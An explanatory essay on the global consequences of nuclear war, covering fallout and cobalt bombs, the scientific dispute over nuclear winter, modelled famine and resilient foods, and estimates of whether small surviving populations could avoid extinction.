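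In 2026 the University of Exeter announced in *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* that about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by soot from a small war would come down in the southern hemisphere. That share could be mistaken for a large dose, but the study's supplement, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, shows at most about 10 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre after ten years. Simon, in *Radiation doses and cancer risks in the Marshall Islands*, estimates that nuclear tests deposited at least 1,400 on the southern atolls, which had the lightest fallout in that country. By the supplement's conversion factor, 10 becquerels per square metre would add about 0.13 millisieverts over fifty years, less than a person receives from natural background radiation in a month. The model includes only the tenth of the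 caesium assumed to escape and stick to soot, but ten times that dose would still be small.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) excluded fallout, but better estimates may come from a United Nations scientific panel. The panel is now updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The proposal for the panel's study, which an opinion article on Common Dreams supported, covered radiation as well as climate.

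### Damaged reactors

A nuclear power station contains far more long-lived radioactive material than a bomb produces. Bomb debris is much more radioactive at first but decays quickly. According to Pittock and colleagues, the gamma radiation from a reactor's core would match that from a one-megaton bomb after about five days and far exceed it after a year. The ponds that hold used fuel are a greater long-term danger than the core, and they usually lack the core's protective building. One reactor and its pond can contain more strontium-90 than 1,000 megatons of bombs would create.

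In the worst case Pittock and colleagues calculated, nuclear warheads vaporised 100 reactors, 100 fuel stores and a reprocessing plant, raising the fifty-year dose in the worst-affected band from 33 rads to 95. An earlier study they cite found that such an attack on the American nuclear industry could leave about 60 per cent of the country's grain-growing capacity on land where strontium exceeded the limits of the time.

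Many researchers think a warhead is very unlikely to vaporise a reactor core completely. It would have to break through about a metre of reinforced concrete and a steel vessel about 10 centimetres thick, then lift the fuel into its cloud. Reactors that weren't attacked could still melt down if their cooling systems lost power and their crews had fled. A meltdown releases mainly the more volatile materials, so it would contaminate a much smaller area than a vaporised core, but it could still force survivors off good farmland near the plant.

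### Could fallout kill everyone?

Fallout from a one-megaton bomb that gets its whole yield from fission would be lethal over about 1,300 square kilometres. A simple calculation gives 50,000 square kilometres, nearly forty times as much, and at that size about a hundred such bombs would cover Europe. The calculation assumes that all the debris comes down after an hour in a perfectly even layer, which Shapiro and colleagues call implausible. Real debris lands unevenly, half of it is too fine to fall locally, and much of its radioactivity decays in the air.

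Most large weapons get only about half of their yield from fission, which cuts the lethal area to 720 square kilometres per megaton. If all 12,187 warheads in the world were one-megaton bombs, far larger than most of them are, and all exploded on the ground, their lethal areas would cover about 6 per cent of the Earth's land, assuming no overlap. Overlapping fallout can make the total larger, by a factor of three in one simulation, but even tripling it would leave more than four-fifths of the land outside the lethal area.

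The physicist Leo Szilard described a way round this limit in a radio discussion on 26 February 1950. A hydrogen bomb could have a jacket of ordinary cobalt, whose atoms would absorb neutrons from the explosion and become cobalt-60. This isotope gives off strong gamma rays and has a half-life of 5.27 years, so it could travel round the world before much of it decayed, and then outlast the supplies in people's shelters. Szilard was warning about where weapons were heading and did not want anyone to build such a bomb.

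For the same yield, ordinary fission products are about 15,000 times more intense than cobalt-60 after an hour. The two are about equal after six months, and after five years the cobalt is 150 times stronger. The share of cobalt-60 left after t years is

0.5^(t ÷ 5.27)

which gives 3.3 per cent after 26 years and 0.09 per cent, or about a thousandth, after 53.

Later in 1950, James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the idea. He found nothing in the physics to rule it out, but he raised two valid objections. He concluded that the device would need an enormous mass of material, and he doubted that the dust would spread evenly enough.

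One gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre gives an outdoor dose of about 0.35 millisieverts an hour. To deliver 6 sieverts in a month, an attacker would need about 24 grams per square kilometre. Wind would also carry the fallout over the oceans, so the attacker would need enough for the Earth's entire surface of 510 million square kilometres, or about 12,000 tonnes of cobalt-60.

| Time after the attack | Share left | Outdoor dose rate (millisieverts an hour) |
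|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 8.3 |
| 5.27 years | 50% | 4.2 |
| 26 years | 3.3% | 0.27 |
| 53 years | 0.09% | 0.008 |

Each atom of cobalt-60 takes one neutron to make, so making 12,000 tonnes would take tens of thousands of megatons of fusion, or thousands of explosions the size of Castle Bravo, even if the cobalt absorbed every neutron. In a British test in Australia in 1957, the cobalt absorbed far fewer than expected. There is no firm evidence that anyone has built a cobalt bomb, though a Russian government newspaper has speculated that the Poseidon torpedo might carry one.

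A tenth of that amount could still kill, though more slowly, because anyone living outdoors would receive nearly 7 sieverts in the first year. But people who spent most of their time in basements would receive less than 1 sievert, and they could scrape the contaminated topsoil off small plots and bury it.

Spreading the cobalt evenly would be even harder. Much of the cobalt from a ground burst would fall nearby, and rain would bring the rest down in patches. In the war that Pittock and colleagues modelled, northern mid-latitudes received about twenty times as much strontium-90 as southern ones. Strontium-90 decays more slowly than cobalt-60, so a long half-life alone does not ensure an even spread between the hemispheres. Very large explosions, or soot that lifts material high into the stratosphere, would narrow the gap. An attacker could also set off bombs in both hemispheres, but would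 still need enough cobalt to give a lethal dose to the least contaminated inhabited places.

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) made the cobalt bomb famous. In it, a war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and people in Melbourne wait for the radiation to drift south and kill them too. Shute was right that fallout can cross the equator and reach countries that took no part in a war. But for Melbourne's latitude, Pittock and colleagues calculated a fifty-year dose of 0.8 rads from ordinary weapons, or 2.7 rads if attackers also vaporised the reactors and fuel stores, compared with a lethal dose of about 450 rads within two days.

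## Famine after a nuclear war, and the dispute over nuclear winter

Most of the world would receive too little fallout to cause radiation sickness, but people there could still starve. Nuclear winter is the cooling and darkening of the Earth by soot that rises from burning cities into the upper atmosphere. If it happened on the scale some climate scientists expect, harvests would fail in countries that took no part in the war, and famine would kill far more people than the explosions. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped to develop the idea, estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill about ten times as many (CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford lecture). Modellers at two American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt that enough soot would reach the upper atmosphere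 to cause a nuclear winter on that scale.

### How smoke could cause a famine

The amount of soot depends first on the targets. Cities hold far more fuel than the prairie around a missile silo, so a strike on the enemy's silos after a false alarm would produce much less soot than the same number of warheads on cities. But many military and industrial targets are in or near cities, and nobody can predict what leaders would choose to hit.

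The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites flammable material within a few kilometres, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and stoves. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires merge into a firestorm, a column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, gives criteria for a firestorm based on the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings alight at once, winds below 13 kilometres an hour and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills.

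The height the soot reaches matters as much as the quantity. Like fine fallout, soot stays in the air for years only if it gets above the rain and into the stratosphere, which begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan but only about 11 kilometres over Hamburg. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher, so a fire does not have to push its smoke all the way up.

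Recent wildfires support this part of the theory. In Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight lifted smoke high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for many months. But that smoke contained at most 0.02 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot. Studies of even a small nuclear war usually assume 5 Tg, 250 times as much.

Scientists describe how long the soot stays up by its e-folding time τ, the time it takes for the mass to fall to about 37 per cent. If M₀ is the starting mass, the mass left after t years is

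M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/τ)

*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) gives the soot an e-folding time, the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount, of 8.7 years. Earlier studies gave 4 to 6.5 years. After ten years, 32 per cent of the soot would remain if the e-folding time were 8.7 years, and 8 per cent if it were 4 years.

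While the soot is in the stratosphere, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools within weeks and rainfall declines. The oceans cool more slowly but can keep temperatures low after the soot has gone. Frosts continue later into spring and start earlier in autumn, and Mills and colleagues found that even a regional war could shorten the growing season by up to 40 days. The heated stratosphere would also lose ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the number of people who could die of famine.

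The first half of this chain is a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that escapes the rain

Errors in the five factors therefore multiply too. If the true value of each were twice its best estimate, the true total would be 32 times the estimated one. The link from stratospheric soot to cooling is much more certain, because climate models give fairly similar results once modellers have specified how much soot there is and where. The later links from cooling to hunger are uncertain again because they depend on what farmers, traders and governments would do.

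### Six wars and their harvests

In 2022 Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University, with colleagues in several countries, modelled how soot from six hypothetical nuclear wars could lead to starvation. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth and largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies, and also includes strikes on China.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
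|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

Xia and colleagues used a climate model to simulate the 15 years after the soot entered the atmosphere over one week in May. They fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into a crop model, which calculated yields of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and of grass. A third model estimated the fish catch from sea temperatures and plankton growth. The team assumed that other crops would decline as much as those four crops, and that meat, milk and eggs would decline with the supply of feed.

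Average temperatures over cropland fell by as much as 1.5 °C in the 5 Tg case and 14.8 °C in the 150 Tg case. For comparison, the global average during the last ice age was about 5 °C below today's. Calories from the modelled crops fell by 7 per cent over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, which would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. They fell by up to 50 per cent with 47 Tg and by about 90 per cent with 150 Tg. The fish catch would shrink less than the harvest, but it could not make up for the lost crops because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

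To estimate how many people would starve, the team assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that half of the grain normally fed to animals would go to people. Each country would then give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest. The last column shows the number of people who would get nothing.

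This rationing rule keeps the death toll down, though it sounds monstrous. In the 150 Tg case, sharing the world's food equally would give each person at most about 650 kilocalories a day. An average body needs 1,145 at rest, so everyone would starve.

The study used the population of 2010, about 6.7 billion people in the countries it covered. The worst case therefore kills about 80 per cent of them and leaves roughly 1.4 billion alive. That would be the greatest loss of life in history, but the estimate does not imply extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly.

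### What drives the total

The 5 billion figure depends heavily on the size of the war. It assumes 4,400 warheads on urban targets, more than all nuclear states together have deployed today. But a smaller war would not necessarily produce proportionally less soot. Each of the 500 weapons in the 47 Tg case produces about 94,000 tonnes of soot, compared with about 34,000 tonnes for each of the 4,400 in the largest case. The difference comes from assumptions about which cities burn and how much fuel they contain.

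In the smaller wars, the end of trade does more damage than the weather. Xia and colleagues calculated that if countries had stopped trading food in 2010, without any war or cooling, their own production could have supported only 94.8 per cent of people. The other 5.2 per cent are about 350 million people, more than the 255 million who go without food in the 5 Tg war. The war figure is lower because people in that scenario also eat animal feed. If trade continued and food were shared equally, the world would have enough food after the 5 Tg war even if farmers kept all their animals.

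With 47 Tg of soot, feeding everyone would take more effort, but farms could still do it if people ate all the grain now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The table's forecast of 2.5 billion deaths in this case therefore depends as much on how people would behave as on the climate. In the 150 Tg case, no combination of these measures would be enough. Eating all the food that households now waste would save about 260 million people but leave more than 5 billion without food.

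Where people live matters too, because the cooling is worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere. These are the changes in available calories in the second year, with half of the animal feed going to people:

| | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +70.8% | −0.5% | −78.9% | −99.1% |
| Russia | +25.3% | −56.1% | −88.7% | −99.0% |
| China | −2.1% | −40.6% | −81.5% | −99.6% |
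| India | −1.4% | −0.2% | −17.8% | −65.0% |
| World | +13.5% | −5.7% | −36.7% | −77.1% |

The United States grows so much animal feed that its people could have more to eat after a small war than before it. Australia would do better than most countries even in the worst case, because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops and would grow well in a cooler climate. Southern islands such as New Zealand would also suffer less, so researchers consider them as refuges.

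The estimate omits things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, ultraviolet damage to crops and the loss of pollinating insects. The count also stops after two years, although harvests in the 150 Tg case are worst in the third and fourth. The team may also have overstated the famine by assuming that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or grow food in new ways, and that demand for food would not fall as people died. Each case above 5 Tg rests on a single run of one climate model. The assumption that the soot reaches the stratosphere matters more than any of these gaps.

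### The first nuclear winter and its retreat

In 1983 Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study that made nuclear winter famous, known as TTAPS after their initials. It found that a war of several thousand megatons could cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and cool land to between −15 and −25 °C. But TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to keep the land warm. Models with oceans and winds soon gave milder results. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider judged the most apocalyptic version very improbable, though they still expected serious harm to farming.

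Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, concludes that the large studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically. Sagan argued that a first strike would therefore be self-defeating, because a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering any retaliation could still starve in the cold that followed. Edward Teller, the physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who had championed the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a propagandist and stressed how much was unknown.

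Sagan also damaged the theory's reputation by warning in 1991 that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and had little effect beyond the region.

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007 with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. In it, Robock, Oman and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They found years of cooling and reduced rainfall. The cities in their scenario contained a lot of fuel, and the strong subtropical sun heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere. Most of the current dispute is about this scenario.

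### How well modern cities burn

Mills and colleagues, who belong to the same research community as Robock, estimated from population and fuel data that the cities would produce 5 Tg of soot. Instead of simulating the fires, they placed the soot directly into their climate model at heights of 9 to 13.5 kilometres. In the model, sunlight heated the soot, and most of it rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

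In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory tried to calculate this step instead of assuming it. They simulated the fireball, the fires and the rising smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, and rain removed much of it within two months. The remaining soot had small effects on the climate for up to five years. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

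When Reisner and colleagues simulated 5 Tg of soot at the heights Mills and colleagues had used, they found similar cooling. So the two groups largely agree about how soot at those heights would affect the climate, but disagree about whether city fires would lift it there.

Robock's group objected above all to the choice of city. The Los Alamos researchers did not want to name a foreign city as a target, so they simulated a suburb of Atlanta, for which they had good data. Hess reports that the group calculated that the suburb held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area the bomb would burn, and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. Both are far below the 40 needed for a firestorm. The group's estimates for the 50 most fuel-rich targets in India and Pakistan range from 126 to 945. The group also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire, whereas the fires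 of the Second World War burned for hours. Its other objection was that the simulation left out moisture. When water vapour condenses in a smoke column, it releases heat that can push the smoke higher.

In a 2019 reply, Reisner and colleagues repeated the simulation with more fuel. Going from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and 720 kilograms raised it about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They also argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which the blast would turn into rubble that smothers fires. Moisture could help the soot rise, but it could also cause rain that washes more of the soot out. Their estimate of 3.7 Tg of soot was probably 10 to 100 times too high, since they had assumed that all the carbon in the fuel became soot.

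One of these corrections raises the soot estimate and the other lowers it. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, and dividing that by between 10 and 100 gives 0.2 to 2.2 Tg. The upper end is less than half of what Mills and colleagues assumed, a smaller gap than the two sides' conclusions suggest. The soot's effect would then depend on its height.

Researchers at Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, tested how the outcome depended on the amount of fuel. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found that if 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. If 160 kilograms burned per square metre in 100 simultaneous fires like the great firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science gives the cooling for dense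 cities as 1 to 1.5 °C.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues | Wagman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Dense South Asian cities | Suburb of Atlanta | Light or heavy fuel |
| Soot | 5 Tg, assumed at 9–13.5 km | 3.7 Tg, mostly below 12 km | Reaches the stratosphere only with heavy fuel |
| Climate effect | Severe, more than ten years | Small, up to five years | None with light fuel, about four years of reduced sunlight with heavy fuel |

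The Livermore result is the most useful of the three, because it explains how the other two could both follow from their assumptions. It also predicts a considerably shorter winter. But it does not show which fuel figure is right for a modern city after a nuclear explosion. A tonne of furniture under collapsed concrete counts as fuel in an inventory but may hardly burn. Robock's group rightly objects that an American suburb is a poor stand-in for central Karachi, but so is Hiroshima, with its wooden houses, as the Los Alamos team points out.

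Ross emphasises who employs the scientists. He says university researchers tend to find severe effects, while the critics work for laboratories that design nuclear weapons, would benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy and do not collaborate with the university groups. This is a good reason to want independent checks of the Los Alamos work, but it doesn't show that the physics is wrong. It also doesn't fit Livermore well, since that weapons laboratory found cooling when enough fuel burned.

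The dispute over 100 small bombs also doesn't settle how the largest wars would affect the climate. Reisner himself estimated in 2019 that attacks would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. A full war between Russia and the United States could hit more than that, though his later simulations of a 100-kiloton weapon over Los Angeles or Chicago did not produce a firestorm.

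More recent papers have added less evidence than their number suggests, because many reuse the same soot estimates or climate runs. One example is the University of Exeter's study of a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the study found the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States. But the team took its figure of 5 Tg of soot from the scenario of a war between India and Pakistan, as Yesina points out, and did not estimate how much fuel there is in Eastern Europe. The study is useful evidence about how winds would spread soot from a more northerly war, but not about whether the soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

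Hess argues that with so many lives at stake, governments should assume the worst case until scientists settle the question. Famine would be a central concern even under a weaker assumption. If there were only a one in ten chance that the largest war would leave 5.34 billion people without food, and nobody would starve otherwise, the expected famine toll would still be 534 million, more than the 360 million direct deaths.

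### What the National Academies would not estimate

In 2021 Congress asked the US National Academies for an independent review, which they published in June 2025. The committee worked partly from classified material on how weapons start fires. It described four plausible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would fire about half of their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve. It criticised earlier studies that had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, because such arsenals no longer exist.

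The committee did no modelling of its own and gives no figures for the soot, cooling or deaths that any of its four war scenarios would cause. The National Academies explain that each step adds uncertainty to the one before, and that the data and tested models needed for a precise estimate do not exist. They regard the climate's behaviour as fairly well understood, but fires, emissions and the responses of ecosystems and human societies as among the least understood steps.

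Both sides can find support in the committee's findings. It accepted that intense fires can carry material to the edge of the stratosphere, and that large amounts of soot there would cool the planet. It doubted that anyone can yet say how much soot a given war would put there, but it did not find nuclear winter unlikely.

The committee's main recommendation was that several modelling teams run the same scenarios and publish the differences in their results, as climate scientists have done for decades with global warming. It also wanted better maps of urban fuel, measurements of what real city fires emit, fire models that can handle rubble, and studies of how crops react to sudden cooling. It did not rank these tasks. It gave the job of coordinating the fuel maps to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees Los Alamos and Livermore. If Ross is right about the laboratories'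 incentives, it will be very important that outside scientists can check the maps.

### The UN panel and the Lancet Commission

The UN panel that is reassessing fallout is also conducting a second review of the wider effects. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create the panel of 21 independent scientists, after a campaign led by Ireland and New Zealand (*Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*). China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. The review is the UN's first study of the subject since 1988. Its scope is broader than the Academies' and covers physical effects and social consequences at local, regional and planetary scales. The panel's report is due in 2027.

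The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings at the World Health Summit on 11 October 2026. It compared 17 threats by how many years of healthy life people could lose to each before 2100. The commission's co-chair, Christopher Murray, had earlier described a threshold for inclusion of a billion life-years over 75 years, according to CSIS's *The "Commission of Commissions"*. Nuclear war and biological weapons made with AI's help stood out as potential threats to humanity's survival, although the commission considered both unlikely. It described the danger from nuclear war as blocked sunlight followed by famine.

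Even the smallest war in Xia's study would reach the billion life-year scale. If each of the 255 million people without food lost 40 years of life, the total would be about 10 billion life-years. That harm depends on the disputed claims about fire and soot, which a ranking of threats by harm cannot settle.

### Feeding people without normal harvests

The famine after a nuclear winter could be smaller than Xia and colleagues calculated if people produced large quantities of food that needs little sunlight or warmth. David Denkenberger, an engineer, and colleagues at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) study these sources of food, which they call resilient foods. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes towards the tropics and build simple greenhouses. Factories could make sugar from wood and straw, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen.

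Seaweed is one of the most promising foods for a nuclear winter. ALLFED researchers calculated that within 9 to 14 months, farms in tropical seas could grow the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food demand, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. Colder surface water would mix with deeper water and bring up nutrients, so seaweed might grow faster after a larger war. People could not live on seaweed alone, but it could replace some animal feed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that combinations of such foods could provide a balanced diet after a war that released 150 Tg of soot.

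The world stores roughly nine months of food. Xia's average supply of 2,855 kilocalories a day includes waste, so if people wasted nothing and lived on 1,911, the stocks would last about thirteen months. Seaweed farms would reach full size at roughly that time if builders started at once, which leaves little margin. Continued harvests would make the stocks last longer, but some stores would have burned, and the rest would not be where people needed them.

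ALLFED's modelling suggests that countries could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths even in a severe nuclear winter if they kept trading and adapted quickly. The group finds no physical obstacle to growing enough food, but expects problems with distribution and cooperation. It admits that nobody has worked out how to keep countries trading after a nuclear war.

This gap is serious because the result depends most on the assumption about trade. In 2007 and 2008, rice exporters restricted sales to protect their own people, and the world price more than doubled although harvests had not failed. A nuclear war would give governments much stronger reasons to hoard. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices, bring down water and power systems and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. ALLFED's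 factories would need electricity, spare parts and ships. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent, and part of that loss would be in addition to the losses from the cold. Nobody has yet grown a full range of crops under the light expected in a nuclear winter, though growth-chamber trials have begun.

Xia and colleagues assume that trade stops completely and farmers hardly adapt, while ALLFED's most hopeful results need both trade and adaptation to work on a scale nobody has attempted. The real outcome would probably lie between these two cases and differ from place to place. Partial cooperation would still save many lives. Neighbouring countries that kept trading with one another could feed people who would otherwise starve, even if the rest of the world had stopped cooperating.

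Governments would also have to act early. Farmers would have to slaughter most of their herds while there was still food in the shops, because grain fed to animals in the first months could not feed people in the second year. If the soot then rained out, the slaughter would have been unnecessary. Satellites and balloons could measure within weeks how much soot had reached the stratosphere, if people could still operate them and report the results.

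## How few survivors would be enough

The largest nuclear famine that climate scientists have modelled would leave about 1.4 billion people alive. For humanity to die out, nearly all of them, on every continent and island, would have to fail to feed themselves or raise children. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) estimates how likely that is for different numbers of survivors. She presents the work as a first step, and her figures are informed guesses, because she spent at most ten hours on any one part and about an hour on some. Very few other people have studied the question.

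### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez supposes that a catastrophe kills a given number of people directly and that civilisation then collapses for more than six months. She asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She gives her conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely", and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) lists the probabilities behind them.

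| Killed directly | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | 10–30% |

Her example of the first case is a pandemic, which leaves roads and power stations standing and the weather normal, so she doubts every region would collapse. If they all did, she expects people to fight over supplies until 10 to 100 million remained. But between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thinks more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills to feed themselves. One reader of Rodriguez's post replied that a collapse in this case hardly makes sense, because half as many people need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms and power stations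 running. Another thought workers would stay home for fear of such a lethal disease.

Some history counts against Rodriguez's optimism. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge Henrich says such explorers lacked and found almost all of it, but a handbook helps only people who have time to practise.

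The second case is closest to a large nuclear war. Rodriguez cites models of a war between Russia and the United States in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the northern hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the southern. She expects farming to remain possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in South America and central Africa. Her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive the famine and violence. They would then have to manage without normal harvests for up to ten years.

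In the third case, attackers have used biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, and the survivors might live in bands too small to last. If bands of ten were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have about 1,900 square kilometres, a square 43 kilometres across. For bands of 100, the square would be 136 kilometres across. People can walk such distances, and rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw them to the same places, though oceans and mountains would cut some bands off. Fear of infection might also keep bands apart for years, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of them would all avoid strangers for a generation. She expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands.

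Rodriguez's best guess is that, even without a damaged climate, extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, when 99.999 to 99.9999 per cent of people have died. She sounded more confident that humanity would survive a year later in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She found it hard to tell a plausible story in which even 80,000 people died out, because they would probably live in groups of about 5,000 in many different places. Neither judgement comes from a model of how such groups would live.

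### Living on what is left

At first, survivors could rely on tinned food, grain, tools, clothes, medicines, vehicles and books left over from the old world. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. People who had never farmed could use the time to learn how.

The grace period for food depends on how much food is left and how many people have to share it. The world's nine months of stored food would feed 6 billion people for a year. Rodriguez assumes that a nuclear war would destroy 55 per cent of supplies, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed states or countries allied with them.

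| Survivors | Share of food left | How long it would last if it never spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100% | 1.5 years |
| 800 million | 45% | 3.4 years |
| 800,000 | 45% | 3,400 years |

Her post gives broadly similar ranges of several months to a year for billions of people, and about a year to a decade or more in the second case. In the interview she said that food for four billion survivors would last only days or weeks, which contradicts her post and doesn't match the size of the world's stocks. For 800,000 people, decay would limit how long supplies lasted. Petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after ten, and medicines generally expire within one to ten years.

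These calculations assume that people die before they can eat the food. That is reasonable for a fast and very lethal disease, but in a nuclear winter most of the dead would starve after the stores had run out. The survivors would still have libraries and hand tools but hardly any grain. Rodriguez accepts that a period of violent competition would use up supplies, but slow starvation would use up far more. Survival after a nuclear war would therefore depend more on farmers and fishers who could already produce food than on leftover supplies.

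### Eight million people in separate groups

Rodriguez also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose that 8 million people survive, one in a thousand, and that they live in n separate groups. If each group has a probability q of dying out, and the groups fail independently, the chance that they all die out is

qⁿ

She sets q at 99 per cent, which is extremely pessimistic for a large group.

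| Number of groups | People in each | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.99⁸⁰⁰ | 0.03%, about 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 0.99⁸⁰ | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.99⁸ | 92% |

With groups of 1,000 or fewer, the chance that all of them die out is practically zero. Eight cities of a million people look far more fragile than 800 towns only because the example gives a city the same chance of dying out as a town. A 99 per cent chance for a city would mean that, in 99 cases out of 100, practically none of its million people managed to eat and raise children, which Rodriguez finds implausible. If each of the 80 groups of 100,000 had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, all 80 would do so about once in 4,600 times.

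### When the groups share a danger

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the groups' failures are unrelated. The same is true of the satellites and radars that warn of missile attacks. Rodriguez warns that her calculations understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked.

Let c be the chance of a shared cause that kills every group, such as a disease that reaches everyone or a winter in which nobody can grow or catch enough food. The chance of extinction becomes

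c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

| Groups, and each one's chance of dying out | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups, 99% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 80 groups, 99% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| 8 groups, 99% | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| 80 groups, 90% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 10% |

In the first and last rows, a rising c soon accounts for almost all of the result. A shared danger of 1 in 3,000 roughly doubles the risk to the 800 towns, and a danger of 1 per cent multiplies it by about 32. Adding more towns would not reduce the shared danger, because their number affects only the second part of the formula. In the middle rows c matters less, but only because the assumed failure rate already makes extinction likely.

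Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that each of the 800 towns has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 99.99 per cent. If the worse figure is right, there is a 92 per cent chance that every town dies out. The overall chance of extinction is then about 9 per cent, compared with 1 in 3,000 if the 99 per cent figure were certain. The risk is higher because life after the war might be harder everywhere than expected, even if no single disaster strikes all the towns.

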